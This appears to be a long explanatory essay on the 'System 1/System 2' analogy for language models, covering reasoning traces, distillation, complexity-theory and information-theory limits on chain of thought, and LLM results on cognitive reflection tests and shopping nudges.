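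In 2023 Shunyu Yao and colleagues brought back tree search in a method called Tree of Thoughts. The model proposes several next steps towards a solution and rates how promising each is. A program keeps the best ones and can go back to earlier steps if those don't work. Yao and colleagues tested the method on the Game of 24, in which a player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. GPT-4 solved 4% of a set of hard games with an ordinary chain of thought and 74% with tree search. They compared the model's token-by-token choices to System 1 and the search to System 2, which put a single chain of thought closer to System 1. Their search depended on the model's own ratings, whereas the search in Hex could use counts of wins and losses.

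Later that year Jason Weston and Sainbayar Sukhbaatar, at Meta, used the name System 2 Attention for a different sort of deliberate step. Attention, the mechanism by which a network draws on earlier tokens, can give weight to irrelevant ones. If a user asks a factual question and adds a mistaken guess, the guess may influence the answer. In System 2 Attention, the model first rewrites the prompt without opinions or irrelevant material, then answers the rewritten prompt with the original removed.

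On factual questions with a user's opinion attached, this rewriting step raised the accuracy of Meta's Llama 2 model from 62.8% to 80.3%. The model scored 82.0% when the researchers left the opinions out, so rewriting recovered most of the accuracy lost to them. This is one of the more direct links between "System 2" and truthfulness, though the step only makes the model less likely to repeat someone else's mistake and adds no knowledge.

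### Turning slow answers into fast ones

This extra text takes time and money to generate. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024), Ping Yu and colleagues at Meta tried to train a model to get the benefit without writing the text. They used System 1 to mean a direct answer and System 2 for any method in which the model writes other text before answering.

One of their tasks is to take the last letter of each word in a phrase and join them, so that "Edgar Bob" gives "rb". The researchers collect questions of this kind without the answers. The model answers each question several times using a slow method, in this case restating the question more clearly before responding. The researchers throw away the intermediate text and compare the final answers. If most answers agree, the researchers keep the question and the majority answer; otherwise, they drop the question. Finally, they train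 the same model on the remaining pairs to give the answer immediately.

For some tasks they used another consistency test, keeping an answer only if it stayed the same after an unimportant change to the question. Neither test uses known correct answers, so both treat agreement as a sign of correctness. That is reasonable when wrong answers vary and correct answers agree. But if the model wrongly answers 10 cents in seven attempts out of eight, that becomes the training answer, and the model learns to give it faster.

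On the letter task, Llama 2 got 30% right when answering directly and 44.5% with the slow method. After distillation, its direct answers were 98% correct. The distilled model could outperform the slow method because the majority vote had removed many of that method's mistakes from the training data. Distilling System 2 Attention also worked well, but distilling chains of thought for school maths problems failed, and the model did about as badly as it would have without that training. Distillation seems to have made some kinds of slow thinking automatic but not others.

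Nye and colleagues had already suggested a similar idea, which was to train a neural network on the decisions of their symbolic checker. They compared this to how people turn slow reasoning into habit. Booch and colleagues gave the example of reading, which people find hard at first and later do without effort.

### Models trained to reason

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to write long reasoning traces. OpenAI compared this to a person thinking for a long time before answering a difficult question. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics exam, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model with different training, solved 12%.

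The Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model, DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025, along with its weights and an account of its training. The company trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by rewarding correct final answers and use of a required format, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. R1-Zero's reasoning traces grew longer during training. Many researchers described such models as moving from System 1 to System 2, including Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*.

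Companies then had to decide whether fast and slow answers should come from the same model. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was a hybrid model that could give both. Anthropic justified this by saying that people use one brain for both quick responses and deep reflection. Alibaba's Qwen3, also a hybrid, followed in April. In August, OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them for each request. With Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic let the model itself decide when to reason at length.

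Automatic switching has the same problem that De Neys raised about people. A router must decide whether a question needs slow thinking before the answer has been worked out, so it has to rely on indirect signs. OpenAI trained its router partly on when users switched models and on measured correctness. Questions like the bat-and-ball problem are hard to route because they look easy, so a router that goes by apparent difficulty will send them to the fast model.

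### Four rival mappings

By this point researchers were using "System 1" and "System 2" for at least four different contrasts. One of them, between model-free and model-based control, comes from research on how people and animals choose actions. Model-free control favors actions that past rewards have made likely, as when someone drives to work by habit, while model-based control predicts the consequences of each action, as when someone compares routes on a map. The program that played Hex is the closest example, although its network learned from searches and not only from rewards. Jang and colleagues cite a 2005 paper on this contrast by Nathaniel Daw and colleagues as the source of dual-system theory, and then describe chain of thought as System 2. But chain of thought need not involve model-based control, since a model can write out its steps without comparing any alternatives.

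The last two columns of the table show how each mapping would classify a chatbot that immediately replies "10 cents" and the same chatbot when it writes out the equation before replying "5 cents".

| Mapping | System 1 | System 2 | "10 cents" at once | Equation, then "5 cents" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer against trace | Answer without written reasoning | Answer after written reasoning | System 1 | System 2 |
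| Neural against symbolic | Neural network | Program with explicit rules | System 1 | System 1 |
| Model-free against model-based control | Learned response, no lookahead | Comparing predicted consequences | System 1 | Unclear; System 1 if it compares no alternatives |
| Base model against added module | The language model | A separate component that reasons or checks | System 1 | System 1 |

Only the first mapping clearly assigns the two replies to different systems. Roitman calls all text generation System 2, which would include both replies. The Hex program's tree search is System 2 under the model-based mapping, but the program writes no reasoning, so the contrast between direct answers and traces doesn't apply to it.

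Usage varies so much that "System 2 improves accuracy" could describe both GPT-3's perfect score with a symbolic program and a gain from writing longer traces.

### A cure, an engineering guide or a misleading comparison

Some researchers have proposed using the analogy to reduce falsehoods. In *Dual Process Theory for Large Language Models*, Bellini-Leite (2024) notes that language models still often give false or invented answers, and that larger models alone might not fix this. He uses a psychological framework to review chain of thought and Tree of Thoughts, which he calls "Type 2 strategies" because they mimic Type 2 reasoning. He suggests that developers could borrow more from psychology, including research on executive functions (the abilities people use to control their own thinking), people's willingness to think things through, and creativity.

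One of the works he cites shows how this might reduce falsehoods. In Chain-of-Verification, which Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues introduced in 2023, a model drafts an answer, writes questions that would check the facts in it, answers them without seeing the draft, and then revises the draft. If the draft says a politician was born in Boston, for example, one question might be where that politician was born. This could catch a false claim that the model makes in the draft but wouldn't repeat when asked directly, though not one that it makes every time.

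Bellini-Leite's article is a review and a proposal, so the case that deliberation makes language models more truthful depends on experiments by others. The comparison with people gives that case only limited support, since deliberation brought people mostly modest gains.

Roitman uses the analogy to help engineers choose between tools, and says explicitly that he isn't claiming neural networks work like human minds. He argues that if a company only needs to know how likely an email is to be spam, a small classifier can give a probability in one pass. Estimating the same probability from a chatbot's yes-or-no answers requires asking it repeatedly. Getting within ε of the true figure with 95% confidence takes up to about 0.96/ε² answers, which is 97 for a margin of 10 percentage points and 9,604 for a margin of one.

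This calculation probably exaggerates the disadvantage of a direct answer. A language model already computes a probability for "yes" as its next token, so an engineer with access to that number needn't ask repeatedly. The argument is stronger for a model that reasons first, because estimating its average probability over possible reasoning traces requires sampling many of them. Even then, Roitman's calculation only covers how much computation it takes to get a probability, not whether that probability is well calibrated.

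Other researchers doubt that the comparison describes what happens inside a model. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, a review of how models make decisions, accepts that chain-of-thought prompting can mimic System 2 thinking, but leaves open whether the processes behind models' biases resemble human ones or whether the biases come mainly from training on human-written text.

Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues object more strongly in a 2025 paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* They argue that calling this text "thinking" encourages users to trust an answer because the steps before it look like careful human thought. Developers usually reward the answer, not the steps, so a trace can look careful without being a sound argument for the answer. Experiments are needed to show whether traces serve the same function in models as slow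 thinking does in people.

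## What theory says extra computation can add

A trace gives a model extra computation, whether or not it counts as "thinking". Theorists have proved some limits on what that computation could achieve, and the proofs don't depend on what goes on inside any particular model. Extra computation can help a great deal with long calculations, because some problems take more sequential steps than a network can perform in one pass, but it can help very little with facts the model never learned.

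### Problems too long for one pass

Most of today's language models are transformers. A longer text gives each layer more positions to process in parallel, but it doesn't add layers. So one pass can carry out only a fixed number of operations that each depend on the one before, however long the problem is.

For some problems that is enough. Suppose a coin starts heads up, and each item in a long list is either "flip" or "leave". To find out which side ends up on top, a network only has to count the flips and check whether the number is even. The order doesn't matter, so the network can count them all at once.

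Rearranging five objects is harder because the order does matter. Start with A B C D E and follow three instructions:

1. Swap the first and third objects, which gives C B A D E.
2. Move the last object to the front, which gives E C B A D.
3. Swap the second and fifth objects, which gives E D B A C.

Following the second instruction before the first would give B D E C A instead, so counting swaps won't work. The obvious method tracks the arrangement after each instruction, which takes as many steps as there are instructions. A faster method merges each pair of neighbouring instructions into a single rearrangement, then merges those in pairs, and so on. This takes 10 rounds for 1,024 instructions and 20 rounds for about a million. The number of rounds still grows slowly with the number of instructions, while a given network has a fixed number of layers.

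The coin problem is in the complexity class TC⁰, which contains the problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority (whether more than half the inputs are 1). In the class NC¹, each gate has at most two inputs, but the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Barrington showed in 1986 that the five-object problem is as hard as any problem in NC¹. Most theorists believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

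In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) build on their earlier proof that a transformer answering directly can solve only problems in TC⁰. The proof holds for transformers that store each internal number in at most a fixed multiple of log n bits, where n is the input length. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results about transformers without a chain of thought tend to put them in TC⁰. So if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer the five-object problem directly at every length.

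Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved the same about two more familiar tasks: evaluating an arithmetic expression with brackets and solving a set of linear equations. They used arithmetic modulo a prime number p, in which counting goes from p − 1 back to 0, so that a fixed vocabulary covers every number. For any fixed number of layers, and any width that grows no faster than a power of the problem's size, some problem is too big for any such transformer to answer directly. The obstacle is how much of the arithmetic has to wait for earlier results, not the total amount, since a wide network can do a lot of arithmetic at once.

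### What written steps add

Once a model has written "C B A D E", it only has to apply the second instruction to that sequence. Feng and colleagues say this increases the model's effective depth in proportion to the length of the trace. They worked out weights by hand to show that five layers are enough to write a correct solution to an arithmetic expression of any length, and that four are enough for the equations.

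Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved more generally that if a circuit with T gates can solve a problem, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve it by writing about T steps. This holds as long as T grows no faster than a power of the input length n. At each step, the transformer looks up the values that feed into one gate, computes that gate's output and writes it down. The transformer needs only a fixed number of bits of precision, but its internal vectors must grow with log n, and the proof allows different weights for each input length. About n written steps are enough for the five-object problem.

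How much a trace adds depends on how its length grows with the problem, as Merrill and Sabharwal's results show.

| Written steps for an input of length n | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most those that a computer can solve with about log n of memory |
| About n | At least those that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve, including the five-object problem |
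| Up to some power of n | Exactly those that a computer can solve in a time that grows as some power of n |

The limits in the table apply to ordinary transformers with limited precision. To prove what transformers can do, Merrill and Sabharwal assumed a slightly unusual kind. In these transformers, attention gives equal weight to the positions it selects and none to the rest, a position can't attend to itself, and the network can normalise part of its internal state separately.

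Li and colleagues explain why a short trace adds little. With about log n steps, the number of possible traces is only some power of n. A circuit with a fixed number of layers could try all of them in parallel and keep the one in which every step follows from the last. Under their assumptions, the transformer therefore stays within the same complexity class that contained it without a trace.

### From possible weights to trained models

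A proof that no weights can solve a problem holds however the model is trained, but a proof that suitable weights exist is less useful because training may never find them. Merrill and Sabharwal point this out about their own results. The impossibility proofs also concern problems that grow without limit, so they don't give the length at which a particular model will fail. A network with dozens of layers might manage thousands of rearrangements in one pass, and the theorems don't imply that a problem as short as the bat-and-ball problem needs a trace.

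Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on the five-object problem. Models that answered directly were right about 20% of the time in most conditions, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. Models that wrote out the successive arrangements solved it. To check whether the extra training on intermediate arrangements explained this, the researchers trained other models to predict the same arrangements without reading them back. These models did much worse, so the benefit came largely from using the written steps.

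He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, proved a limit on any trained transformer whose written trace is deleted or replaced with text that doesn't depend on what the trace contained. The model then has only a fixed number of passes to work out the answer, so it can't do better than the best circuit of a comparable fixed depth. They call that circuit's accuracy the ceiling of the task. Filler tokens, which are meaningless text in place of a trace, can therefore help a model only up to that ceiling.

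If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a model without a trace can do little better than guessing, which is right 1 time in 60, on a version of the five-object problem with 60 allowed rearrangements. He and colleagues trained small transformers on this version, and the results matched the theory. The models were always right with a trace and dropped to chance without it. Models trained to answer directly did well only up to a certain number of instructions, which was higher for models with more layers. Among models trained to write a fixed number of steps, only those with a step for every instruction solved the task.

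When researchers deleted the traces of openly available reasoning models, accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME. This shows that the models relied on their traces, but not that the problems required them. Nobody knows how well a model could do on these problems in a single pass, and one that has learned to write out its reasoning may do badly without it even when one pass could have been enough. Shuffling the sentences of a finished trace did no harm, perhaps because one of them already contained the answer. Their order may still have mattered while the model was writing them.

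Whether training leads a model to use a trace may depend on what the model can already do. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) studies this with a simple mathematical model of an agent that learns from rewards. Thinking earns no reward and doesn't change the agent's surroundings, but it can switch the agent from one behaviour it already has to another. In the paper's example, the agent is in a corridor with ten positions and starts with two habits, walking away from the goal and walking towards it. Training first teaches it to switch to the better habit and then walk. With more training, it walks straight to the goal without switching, because thinking only delays the reward.

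Hanna and Corrado prove that an optimal agent in their model never thinks. However, they let the agent's behaviour be any function of its situation, even one that is very hard to compute. A transformer can't compute every such function without a reasoning trace, so it might still need one for long calculations no matter how well its developers train it.

### Facts that the weights don't contain

A model can't work out a politician's birth year from the question alone. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) uses information theory to show how this limits what reasoning can add.

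Let A be the correct answer, M the trained model, T everything the model writes while working, and R its final answer. The mutual information I(A; M) measures how much knowing M would reduce uncertainty about A. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and the uncertainty over m equally likely answers is log m. All quantities below are conditional on the question.

The true answer A can affect the model's weights M, because the training text may contain it. The weights affect the working T that the model writes, and the model's final answer comes from that working. Without a search tool or a document, A can't affect the final answer in any other way. Given M, the probability of any particular working is the product of the probabilities of its steps, none of which depends on A. So once M is known, T provides no further information about A, or I(A; T | M) = 0.

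The information that M and T together provide about A can then be split in two ways:

I(A; M) + I(A; T | M) = I(A; T) + I(A; M | T).

The second term on the left is zero and the last term on the right can't be negative, so I(A; T) can't exceed I(A; M). The same argument applies to the step from T to R, which gives

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; M).

The data-processing inequality implies that neither a long reasoning trace, nor a majority vote over many attempts, nor a model checking its own work can give the final answer more information about the truth than the weights contain.

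To turn this into a limit on accuracy, Zhao and colleagues consider what they call arbitrary facts. Each of m candidate answers is equally likely to be correct, and other facts provide no clue. Let P be the chance of an error. Someone who has seen the model's answer may still be unsure whether it is right, which accounts for at most log 2 of uncertainty. If it is wrong, they may also be unsure which candidate is right, which accounts for at most log m. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most log 2 + P log m. It must also be at least log m − I(A; M), since the answer can't convey more information than the weights contain. Putting the two together gives a form of Fano's inequality:

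P ≥ 1 − (I(A; M) + log 2) / log m.

Suppose there are 1,000 candidates and the weights contain 1 nat of information about the right one. Since log 1,000 is about 6.91, the error rate is at least 1 − 1.69/6.91, or about 75%, however long the model reasons. The true error rate could be much higher. If the 1 nat only narrowed the 1,000 candidates to 368 equally likely ones, the model would be right once in 368 guesses.

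The bound is also loose when the model has no information about the answer (I(A; M) = 0). It then gives an error rate of at least 90%, but a random guess among 1,000 candidates is wrong 99.9% of the time. The gap arises mostly because the bound allows a full log 2 of uncertainty about whether the answer is right, when it is almost certainly wrong. If the model always names a candidate, a more exact version of the inequality gives 99.9% here and about 78% in the example with 1 nat.

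Abstentions count as errors in this bound, but not as hallucinations. With 1 nat, accuracy can be at most about 25%. A model that answers half the questions must therefore answer at least 25% of all questions incorrectly, and one that answers 80% must answer at least 55% of all questions incorrectly. If longer reasoning made a model answer more often without adding correct answers, its hallucination rate would rise. Zhao and colleagues found this in several models, but the theory doesn't predict how often a model will answer.

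Real facts are rarely arbitrary. If most of a country's politicians were born in its capital, a model could often guess a politician's birthplace correctly without knowing anything else about the person. A model can also use one fact to estimate another, such as a birth year from a graduation date. The data-processing inequality still holds in these cases, but the error bound is weaker because there was less uncertainty to begin with.

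The inequality is also consistent with the theorems about long calculations. In the bat-and-ball problem, the question determines the answer, so there is no uncertainty for the weights to reduce and the bound doesn't limit accuracy. Information theory treats everything that follows from the given information as already known, however much work it takes to derive, and a trace can do that work.

### Facts that are hard to reach

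Some facts also take computation to retrieve, even though the weights contain them. Zhao and colleagues call a question compute-limited if the model has the relevant information but fails to extract or use it. For example, a model asked for the birth year of a mayor's predecessor may have the predecessor's name and birth year in its weights, yet fail to combine them in one pass. Writing down the name first could help. A question is information-limited if the weights contain little or nothing about the answer, and more reasoning can't make up for that lack of information.

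Many questions require both recall and reasoning. A science question may require the model to recall a principle and then apply it, and a longer trace can help with the application but still leave the principle missing. A search tool gives the model another source of information about the answer, and longer reasoning can then find and use more of it. Zhao and colleagues saw this when they tested one model with and without search.

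Reasoning can still improve factual recall under the theorem, because I(A; M) includes everything the weights contain about the answer, even if the model would never reveal it in a direct answer. Nobody has a practical way to measure this quantity for a particular fact in a large model, and a wrong direct answer doesn't show whether the fact is missing or just hard to retrieve. If reasoning improves accuracy on recall questions by more than better guessing could, some of those questions must have been compute-limited.

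### Why more steps could lower accuracy

So far, extra steps have been useful or useless, but they could also do harm, because each one is another opportunity for a mistake. Yuyang Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When More Is Less*, used this idea to explain why accuracy can follow an inverted U, rising as traces get longer and then falling. According to Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, the chance of an error at each step in the simplest version is

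E = T / (N · M).

Here T is the difficulty of the task, N is the number of steps and M is now the model's capability. Dividing the task into more steps makes each step easier.

This formula accounts for the rise but not the fall. If every step has to be right, the chance of success is (1 − T/(NM)) multiplied by itself N times. With T/M = 0.8, that is 20% for one step, 42% for six and 45% for fifty, and it never comes down again. For accuracy to fall, each extra step must carry some risk that doesn't shrink as the steps get smaller. As an illustration, add a 1% chance at every step of a slip such as miscopying a number:

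accuracy = [(1 − T/(NM)) × 0.99]ᴺ.

Accuracy is now about 20% for one step, 40% for six and 27% for fifty. Six steps is the best length for this model, while a model twice as capable would do best with three. Wu and colleagues also found that the best length gets shorter as models become more capable. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) makes the same prediction using a different theory.

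Guo and colleagues propose that errors also become more likely as the trace goes on, because attention gets worse at picking out the relevant earlier steps. In their model, the chance of an error at step d is

ε(d) = ε₀ + γd/L,

where ε₀ is the starting error rate, γ is how fast attention decays and L is roughly how many steps the model can keep track of. The chance of getting through m steps without an error is then at most

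exp(−mε₀ − γm(m + 1)/(2L)).

For GPT-4o, the researchers' values correspond to an error rate that starts at about 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step. That limits accuracy to 77% for 10 steps and 34% for 30, whereas a steady 2% error rate would limit it to 55% for 30. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed 10 moves and 34% of those that needed 30. This match is limited evidence for their model, because they had estimated the error rates from accuracy figures like these. The spread of attention that they measured also explains only about 11% of the growth in errors that their model requires. Puzzles that need 30 moves are also harder than those that need 10, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that reasoning for longer about the same puzzle would do harm.

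In both models, any mistake makes the final answer wrong, but a reasoning model may notice a mistake and correct it. Suppose its reasoning has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and, once wrong, a 9% chance per step of being corrected. Over a long trace, the chance that the reasoning is correct would settle at 90%. Without any correction, it would fall to about 5% after 300 steps. Whether longer traces reduce accuracy therefore depends on how often models correct themselves, which these formulas can't predict.

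*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports the inverted U in two families of real, open models, Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, on mathematics problems. Such patterns may arise partly because harder questions produce longer traces, as *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) suggests. For the AIME problems, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* adjusts for this by comparing each trace with others for the same problem. But a model that has made a mistake may keep writing because it can't find an answer, in which case the mistake caused the long trace rather than resulting from it.

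## Language models on tests of intuitive error

In theory, a language model could solve a problem as short as the bat-and-ball problem in one pass through its network. To find out whether models do this, researchers have given them the kinds of problems that psychologists use on people. Each problem contains a lure, so wrong answers are informative as well as right ones.

Suppose two models each get 40% of such problems right and differ only in their wrong answers. When the first is wrong, it always gives the lure, while the second gives unrelated numbers. The first model seems to process the question well enough to take the shortcut, so a second look might correct it. The second probably can't handle the question at all, so a second look would probably not help much.

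### From nonsense to lures to right answers

In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) compared 455 people with ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4. They wrote 150 problems, 50 on each of the three patterns in Frederick's test. In one problem, a colony of bats doubles in size every day and takes 60 days to fill a cave. People tend to say the cave was half full on day 30, but the correct answer is day 59.

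The earliest and smallest models mostly gave answers that were neither correct nor the lure, such as "a lot". Two of the smaller versions of GPT-3 got 15% right, but apparently by accident. They tended to repeat the number that appeared most often in the question, whatever the problem was, and all but one of their correct answers were to problems where that number happens to be right, like the one about machines and widgets.

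Lures, the tempting wrong answers, made up less than 5% of answers from the early models, 21% from a mid-sized GPT-3, and 70% to 90% from the largest versions of GPT-3. People gave the lure 55% of the time. So as the models got better at processing the questions, they at first became more prone to this mistake than people are, but ChatGPT almost never made it.

| | Correct | Lure | Other wrong answers |
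|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| GPT-3, told to use algebra | 28% | 29% | 43% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| ChatGPT-4, told to give only a short answer | 88% | 10% | 2% |

GPT-3 answered in a phrase or a sentence, whereas ChatGPT-3.5 wrote out some reasoning in 97% of its answers and ChatGPT-4 in 85%. This written reasoning may explain the improvement. Hagendorff and colleagues tested that by prompting GPT-3 to reason and by preventing the ChatGPT models from doing so.

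With "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" added to the questions, GPT-3 wrote out steps every time. The share of answers that matched the intuitive lure fell by 51 percentage points, but the share of correct answers rose by only 23. The remaining 28 points were new mistakes, because the model often set up the algebra badly or made errors carrying it out. In Evans and Stanovich's terms, writing out steps helped GPT-3 override the lure much more than it helped GPT-3 find a better answer.

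Then they told the ChatGPT models to give the shortest possible answer without explaining it. ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well as before. ChatGPT-4's accuracy dropped from 95% to 88% in this comparison, and a tenth of its answers were lures. Written reasoning helped ChatGPT-4, but it accounts for only a small part of the gap between GPT-3's 5% and ChatGPT-4's 96%. Most of ChatGPT-4's right answers didn't depend on it, much as most people who ended up right in Bago and De Neys's experiments had been right the first time.

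### Knowing a fact and overlooking it

Arithmetic puzzles are a weak test of whether a model states facts correctly. Hagendorff and colleagues also used 50 semantic illusions, which are questions that contain a hidden false assumption. The classic example is "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many people answer "two", although they know the Ark was Noah's. Another question, about the architect of the Sagrada Família, puts the church in the wrong city. The tempting response is to answer "Antoni Gaudí" and ignore the mistake.

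A model might give the lure only because it lacks a relevant fact, such as the location of the church. To rule this out, the researchers asked for that fact in a new conversation whenever a model gave the lure, and they counted the answer as a lure only if the model stated the fact correctly. GPT-3 gave the lure on 72% of the illusions and a correct answer on 18%. ChatGPT-3.5 was correct on 74% and ChatGPT-4 on 88%.

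Telling GPT-3 to think carefully and check the question for invalid assumptions raised its share of correct answers from 18% to 54%. This is one of the clearer cases of a prompt getting a model to use a fact it already had. But the instruction also warned the model that something might be wrong with the question, so some of the gain may have come from the warning rather than more careful processing.

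### Were the problems in the training data?

Frederick's three problems and their solutions are widely available online. Earlier studies had used the problems word for word, so a model could have been repeating a solution from its training data. Hagendorff and colleagues therefore wrote new problems, and used 50 of each type to allow proper statistical comparisons.

New wording prevents a model from reciting the answer to a particular problem, but the model can still reuse a method that works for every problem of that type. All the doubling problems, for example, can be solved by subtracting one from the total time. In another experiment, the researchers showed GPT-3 solved examples before each question. Seven examples raised its accuracy on doubling problems from 12% to 92%, two raised it from 2% to 92% on widget problems, and 30 raised it from 0% to 78% on bat-and-ball problems. If a model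 can learn the method from a handful of examples in a prompt, it could presumably learn it from similar problems in its training data.

The researchers accept something close to this, suggesting that ChatGPT's short answers reflect a well-developed intuition like the kind people get from earlier exposure to similar tasks. They could only speculate about where it came from, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of ChatGPT's training. Exposure to web pages alone doesn't seem to be enough, since GPT-3 had probably seen Frederick's problems too and still gave the intuitive wrong answer 80% of the time.

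Newer models show signs of such practice. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight models on 20 kinds of trap question, and they did best on questions about growth and scale, with an average accuracy of 95%. Tang suggests that the models had already encountered many classic examples, such as the lily pad problem. People can have the same advantage. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues, 2026) gave 471 adults a published reflection test, and between 41% and 75% had seen each problem before. The lure rate was 16% among people who had seen a problem and 34% among those who hadn't, though people who remember such puzzles may also be better at them.

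Because of contamination, a high score on familiar puzzles is poor evidence that a model can avoid unfamiliar traps, though it is still good evidence that the model can avoid familiar ones without writing any reasoning.

### Training a model towards one style

Ziabari and colleagues changed the model instead of the prompt. Each of their 2,000 questions had a shortcut answer and an analytical answer, both acceptable. Cognitive scientists wrote examples for ten well-known shortcuts, GPT-4o generated the rest from those examples, and the scientists checked the results and revised about a fifth of them.

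The researchers then used preference training, which adjusts a model's weights to make one of two answers to the same question more likely relative to the other. They trained "fast" versions of the open models Llama 3 and Mistral toward the shortcut answers and "slow" versions toward the analytical answers, then tested them on 13 benchmarks. For Llama 3, one of the two training methods gave these accuracies on six of the benchmarks.

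| Benchmark | Fast style | Original model | Slow style |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-equation word problems (SingleEq) | 77.2% | 90.7% | 94.4% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.5% | 79.4% |
| Joining the last letters of words | 83.8% | 84.0% | 86.2% |
| Yes-or-no questions with unstated steps (StrategyQA) | 68.2% | 67.6% | 60.9% |
| Everyday social situations (SIQA) | 72.2% | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Everyday physical tasks (PIQA) | 83.9% | 83.2% | 81.2% |

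The slow style scored higher than the fast style on all six arithmetic benchmarks and most of the symbolic comparisons, but lower on all five commonsense benchmarks. On those five, the fast style beat the original model by at most about 2.5 percentage points, and much of its lead over the slow style came from the slow training making Llama 3 worse.

Some of those commonsense losses are hardly errors. On a question about what a kindergarten teacher does before nap time, the slow model chose "encourage quiet behavior", but the benchmark's answer was "tell a story". Both are true of many teachers. The benchmark rewards the answer most people would expect, so a model that considers less typical possibilities will lose points without giving a false answer.

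Both models wrote a response before giving a final answer, and those first responses were about equally long, so the experiment did not compare answering directly with reasoning first. It is better evidence about the style of reasoning than about its amount. When the researchers trained models on mixtures of the two kinds of answer, accuracy shifted gradually from one model's level to the other's, with no abrupt switch from fast to slow thinking.

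They also tried choosing between the two styles for each question, without further training. A formula picked the model whose word choices were less uncertain and whose uncertainty varied less. With the best weighting they tried, this method beat the original Llama 3 on 12 of the 13 benchmarks.

### Less familiar traps

Tang wanted questions that people would find trivial but that would trigger a misleading shortcut. One asks whether to walk or drive to return a rental car when the agency is across the street. Another asks whether someone whose internet connection is down should google the solution or call the provider. The test had 100 questions, five of each kind. The best of the eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, got 80.3% right, and the oldest, GPT-4o and its smaller variant, got 39.7%.

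Extended thinking raised the overall scores of the two models tested both with and without it, from 77.3% to 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 70.7% to 74.0% for GPT-5.4. Changes within some categories were much larger and went in both directions. GPT-5.4 gained 26.7 percentage points on questions about social intent and lost 26.7 on questions about everyday physics. Tang calls this an overthinking paradox, in which a model abandons a correct first answer after further reasoning.

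The data are too limited to support that. Tang reports ten runs per question, but the stated total of 300 responses per model implies three, and the published percentages fit three. If there were three runs, thinking corrected a net 9 or 10 answers out of 300, and the supposed damage in physics was four answers out of 15. With thinking off, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 6 percentage points higher when the questions were translated into Chinese, twice the gain that thinking produced on the English questions. Tang didn't test people, so the claim that anyone would find these questions easy is an assumption.

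Answering a trap question is different from understanding what makes it a trap. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models to supply new problems for a reflection test. Each problem needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and couldn't copy a published test. In half the sessions the models had to invent problems, and in the other half to find existing trick questions that weren't already in such tests. When a problem failed, the model explained what had gone wrong, wrote itself advice and tried again.

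Only 59 of the 256 first attempts were valid. After reflection, the average pass rate rose from 23% to 44%, but the models retried only their failures and kept their successes, so the rate could not fall. If every retry had the same 23% chance of passing as a first attempt, the rate would have reached 0.23 + 0.77 × 0.23, or about 41%. This comparison is rough because the weaker models had more failures to retry, but it suggests that luck could explain most of the gain.

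The models' mistakes support the same conclusion. In about 81% of classifiable cases, the model repeated the kind of failure it had just been asked to correct. Models marketed for their reasoning ability did no better than the others. However, the scoring was strict, because any one of three language-model judges could fail a model on a problem, and somewhat noisy, because the judges' verdicts agreed only moderately with those of human raters.

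### Reasoning and persuasion

Besides wrong numbers, lures can include nudges, the small features of an online shop's page that steer customers without removing any options. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) sent 3,600 AI agents to a simulated online grocery to choose one of two products in each of six categories. The agents ran on six models, half with reasoning disabled and half with it set to high.

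The shop preselected one product for some agents. Such a default is usually thought to work on automatic thinking, because keeping it takes no effort. For other agents, the shop labelled one product as having the highest customer satisfaction. This label is supposed to work through reflection, because a shopper has to consider what it means. The researchers varied which product they promoted, so an agent that ignored the nudge would pick the promoted one half the time.

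| | Reasoning off | Reasoning high |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | about 50% | about 50% |
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
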